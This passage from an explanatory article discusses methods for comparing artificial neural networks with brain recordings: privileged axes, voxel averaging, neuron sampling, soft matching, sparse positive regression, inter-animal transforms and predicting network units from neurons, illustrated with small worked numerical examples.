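| Place | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) |
| Food | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) |
| Body | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5) |

The geometry is the same in both versions, but each stimulus activates one neuron in the native version and changes the activity of four in the rotated version. A downstream cell that fires when its total input passes a threshold needs only one connection to detect faces perfectly from the native code. It needs two connections for the rotated code, for example to the second and third neurons, whose responses add up to 1 for a face and to 0 or less for everything else. With just one connection to the rotated code, the cell would receive an input whose correlation with the presence of a face is at most 0.58.

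These advantages explain why a brain might benefit from such axes, but they don't fully explain why different brains and networks should arrive at the same ones, since several codes could be equally efficient. Natural images and sounds may have only a few sets of axes that allow a sparse code, in which case pressure for efficiency would lead different systems to similar axes.

Alternatively, the axes may reflect categories that matter to people, such as faces, places and food. Srivastava and colleagues consider this explanation but point out that artificial networks also contain class-selective units, even though these categories have no biological significance for them.

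### What voxels and electrodes can show

Shared axes in fMRI data don't necessarily mean shared tuning in single neurons, because a voxel can contain hundreds of thousands of neurons. Suppose half the neurons in a region respond only to faces and half only to places, each with a strength of 1. If the two kinds are mixed at random, a voxel with 100,000 neurons will nearly always have between 49.7% and 50.3% face neurons. Its average responses to faces and places will both be about 0.5, typically differing by about 0.003, so the voxel will show almost no selectivity even though every neuron in it is perfectly selective.

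If the face neurons instead lie together in patches larger than a voxel, some voxels respond almost only to faces. A match between two people's voxels is therefore evidence about both how neurons are tuned and how the cortex groups similar ones. A poor match could mean that two people have the same kinds of neuron in different arrangements.

RSA and CKA ignore rotation, but averaging neurons into voxels is not a rotation, so it changes the geometry they compare. In the randomly mixed region, averaging makes the distance between the responses to a face and a place very small relative to the measurement noise, so RSA and CKA would miss the distinction, just as matching would.

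The electrodes that Cao and colleagues used in the fusiform gyrus have a similar limitation. They measured high-frequency electrical activity, which reflects the average firing of nearby neurons, so the axis coding found there is a property of small populations of neurons. The researchers recorded single neurons only in the medial temporal lobe.

Recording single neurons avoids the averaging but creates a sampling problem. Suppose a region contains 1,000 equally common kinds of tuning, and every animal has all of them. The share of recorded neurons with a counterpart in the other animal's sample is then:

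| Neurons recorded in each animal | Expected share with a counterpart |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

With 100 neurons recorded per animal, a researcher might conclude that the animals have very different tuning when the electrodes have only reached different neurons. This sampling has less effect on the distances between stimuli, because each distance is in effect an average over the recorded neurons, and it takes fewer neurons to estimate an average reliably than a complete list of tuning curves.

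Even with complete recordings from two monkeys, there would be no correct list of neuron pairs, because the monkeys have different numbers of neurons and nobody can identify a cell in one monkey's cortex as the same cell in the other's. Soft matching suits this case better than one-to-one matching because it compares only the proportions of each kind of tuning in the two brains. But the proportions in a small sample of neurons may differ from those in the whole region.

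### Comparing networks with three visual streams

Khosla and Williams suspected that the usual measures were too permissive to show differences in how well networks match the brain, so they used soft matching to revisit two puzzling results. Networks trained only to classify objects had accurately predicted activity in the brain's ventral, dorsal and lateral visual streams. Researchers traditionally associate the ventral stream with object recognition, and the other two with functions such as visually guided action, action recognition and social perception. Vision transformers had also predicted brain activity as well as convolutional networks did, although biology partly inspired the design of convolutional networks.

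The researchers used the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of fMRI responses to photographs. Four people had each seen the same 1,000 images three times. They compared these people's responses with the second-to-last layer of four networks trained on ImageNet. The networks were AlexNet and ResNet50, which are convolutional, a vision transformer, and a hybrid in which a transformer processes features from a ResNet50.

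The linear prediction score was the correlation between actual responses to held-out images and the responses predicted by a regularised regression from each network's units to each voxel. These scores barely differed between networks or between streams. With soft matching, however, the convolutional networks matched the ventral stream better than the transformers did, and all the networks matched the ventral stream better than the other two streams.

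Khosla and Williams note that these results agree with an intuitive understanding of the networks and the brain. This agreement makes the measure more plausible, but using it to validate the measure is partly circular. Researchers compare networks with brains to find out whether convolutional networks are better models of the ventral stream. If they trust a measure because it scores convolutional networks higher, those scores aren't independent evidence that convolutional networks are better models. Khosla and colleagues also report that their measures of axis alignment separate models that standard measures hardly distinguish, but a measure can separate models for reasons that have little to do with how well the models explain the brain.

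The transformers may score lower because of their architecture. The last layers of AlexNet and ResNet50 before the output apply ReLU to each unit, while a vision transformer's final representation comes from the residual stream. This difference alone may make the transformer's axes less privileged. A transformer could then contain the same visual information as a convolutional network, in the same geometry, and still score lower.

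Randomly rotating each network's activations and repeating the comparison would test this. The regression scores would stay the same, because the usual penalty on the weights treats all directions alike. If the convolutional networks' advantage disappeared under soft matching, it would have come from their axes. If it remained, the networks would differ in some other way, such as their geometry.

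The result for the three streams needs a different explanation, because the same network units appear in every comparison. Networks trained on objects may actually resemble the ventral stream more closely. The ventral stream may also group similar neurons into larger patches, giving its voxels purer tuning and closer matches to network units. Differences in measurement noise could matter too, but they should also have affected linear prediction.

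Tests with an answer known in advance provide better validation. Soft matching passed one such test by giving higher similarity scores to the same brain region in different people than to different regions.

### Between regression and strict matching

Linear regression can predict a voxel from any weighted sum of a network's units, while matching requires a unit with similar tuning. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* uses a method between the two, predicting each voxel from a small number of units with only positive weights. This is meant to align tuning curves while mixing and reweighting the units as little as possible.

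Allowing negative weights in a regression can greatly change a network's score. Suppose a voxel responds only to faces, and a network has one unit that responds equally to faces and places and another that responds only to places. Ordinary regression can subtract the second unit from the first, which predicts the voxel perfectly and gives a score of 1. If weights can't be negative, the best prediction uses only the first unit and has a correlation of 0.71 with the voxel, assuming the face and place signals are uncorrelated and equally strong. A network with a dedicated face unit would score 1 under both methods.

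Prince (2024), in *A Case for Sparse Positive Alignment of Neural Systems*, found that typical regression analyses of face and scene selectivity didn't distinguish a network whose tuning was aligned with the brain's from one whose tuning was misaligned. Prince proposed a measure called *tuning reorientation*, which favours networks that reach a high score with little distortion of their original feature space. This measure separated models that had looked equally good.

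Positive weights make sense for voxels, because a voxel's signal is roughly the sum of the activity of the neurons inside it. They are harder to justify for single neurons. Many of the neurons that Karantzas and colleagues studied fire less when a certain feature appears, and a positive mapping can reproduce that only if the network has a unit whose response also drops for that feature.

Researchers could also use brain data to set how strict the comparison should be. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* recommends using the strictest set of functions that can accurately map one subject's responses onto another's. A model then has to match the brain through the same kind of function. A model that needed a general linear map would fail this test if reordering neurons were enough to map one monkey's responses onto another's, but it would be unreasonable to require a unit-by-unit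 match if the monkeys also needed a linear map.

An earlier version of the work, *Inter-animal transforms as a guide to model-brain comparison*, found that a good set of functions has to account for the nonlinear activation function that turns a neuron's input into firing. In recordings from 31 mice, its method for doing this, Inverse-Linear-Nonlinear-Poisson, raised the similarity scores between the same brain areas in different animals.

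An invented example shows why a purely linear map can fall short. Suppose a neuron's firing rate is an exponential function of its input, and a neuron in mouse B receives the average of the inputs to two neurons in mouse A. The rate of the neuron in B is then the square root of the product of the other two:

| Neuron 1 in A | Neuron 2 in A | Neuron in B | Best linear prediction for B |
|---|---|---|---|
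| 1 | 1 | 1 | −19.25 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 30.25 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 30.25 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 79.75 |

The linear prediction explains 75% of the variance but gives an impossible negative firing rate for the first stimulus. Averaging the logarithms of the rates in A and exponentiating the result predicts the neuron in B exactly.

This method is stricter than regression about the activation function, but it still allows any linear mixture of the inputs, so a model can do well without having a counterpart for each neuron. Sparse recordings also make it harder to choose which functions to allow. If two mice have the same kinds of neuron but the electrodes reach different ones, reordering the neurons will fail to align the recordings and a looser map will seem necessary, even though complete recordings would have matched closely.

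### Predicting the network from the brain

Researchers usually use regression to predict brain activity from network activity. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, reports that networks explain only about half the variance of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, and that this share has changed little in ten years. Above an accuracy of about 70%, better image classifiers tend to explain less of the variance in high-level visual neurons.

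This kind of prediction can also miss features that a network represents but the brain doesn't. Suppose a brain region represents two features, A and B, while a network represents A, B, C and D with one unit for each. The network predicts the brain region's responses perfectly, but the brain region can predict only two of the network's four units.

Muzellec and Kar (2026) tested this reverse direction, predicting a network's units from neurons. According to Mineault, they found this harder than predicting neurons from the network, and concluded that some units reflect dimensions that the brain doesn't represent. Networks with adversarial training, meaning training on images altered to fool them, were easier to predict from neurons. Mineault suggests that ordinary networks learn many brittle features that brains lack.

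Some of the asymmetry could come from the recordings. If a neuron's response is half signal and half noise, a network unit that carries the same signal can predict all of the neuron's repeatable activity. In the reverse direction, the neuron explains only half of the unit's variance. The small number of recorded neurons also limits reverse prediction. Predicting one monkey's neurons from another's, with equally large samples, would show how much of the shortfall to expect from noise and sampling. But these problems limit the predictions for every network, so they don't easily explain the result for adversarial training.

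Mineault also considers how this fits with Chen and Bonner's finding that networks and brains share a small set of dimensions. A network can share a few strong dimensions with the brain and also have many weak ones of its own. The weak ones would barely affect linear CKA.

Reverse prediction gives each unit its own score, and these scores depend on the network's axes. In the example with four features, rotating the network so that every unit mixes all four equally leaves the average unchanged but removes the difference between units:

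| Network unit | Variance explained before rotation | Variance explained after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 0% | 50% |
| 4 | 0% | 50% |

If a network's axes were arbitrary, brain recordings would tend to predict all its units about equally well. A clear gap between predictable and unpredictable units, wider than in rotated copies of the network, would therefore be evidence that the native axes separate what the network shares with the brain from what it doesn't.

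York University's *Rethinking brain like artificial intelligence a new study reveals hidden mismatches* (2026) quotes Kar as saying that the method helps identify which parts of a network match brain activity. This could help Kar's autism research, which uses models of the neurotypical brain as a baseline, because units with no counterpart in the brain could make that baseline misleading.
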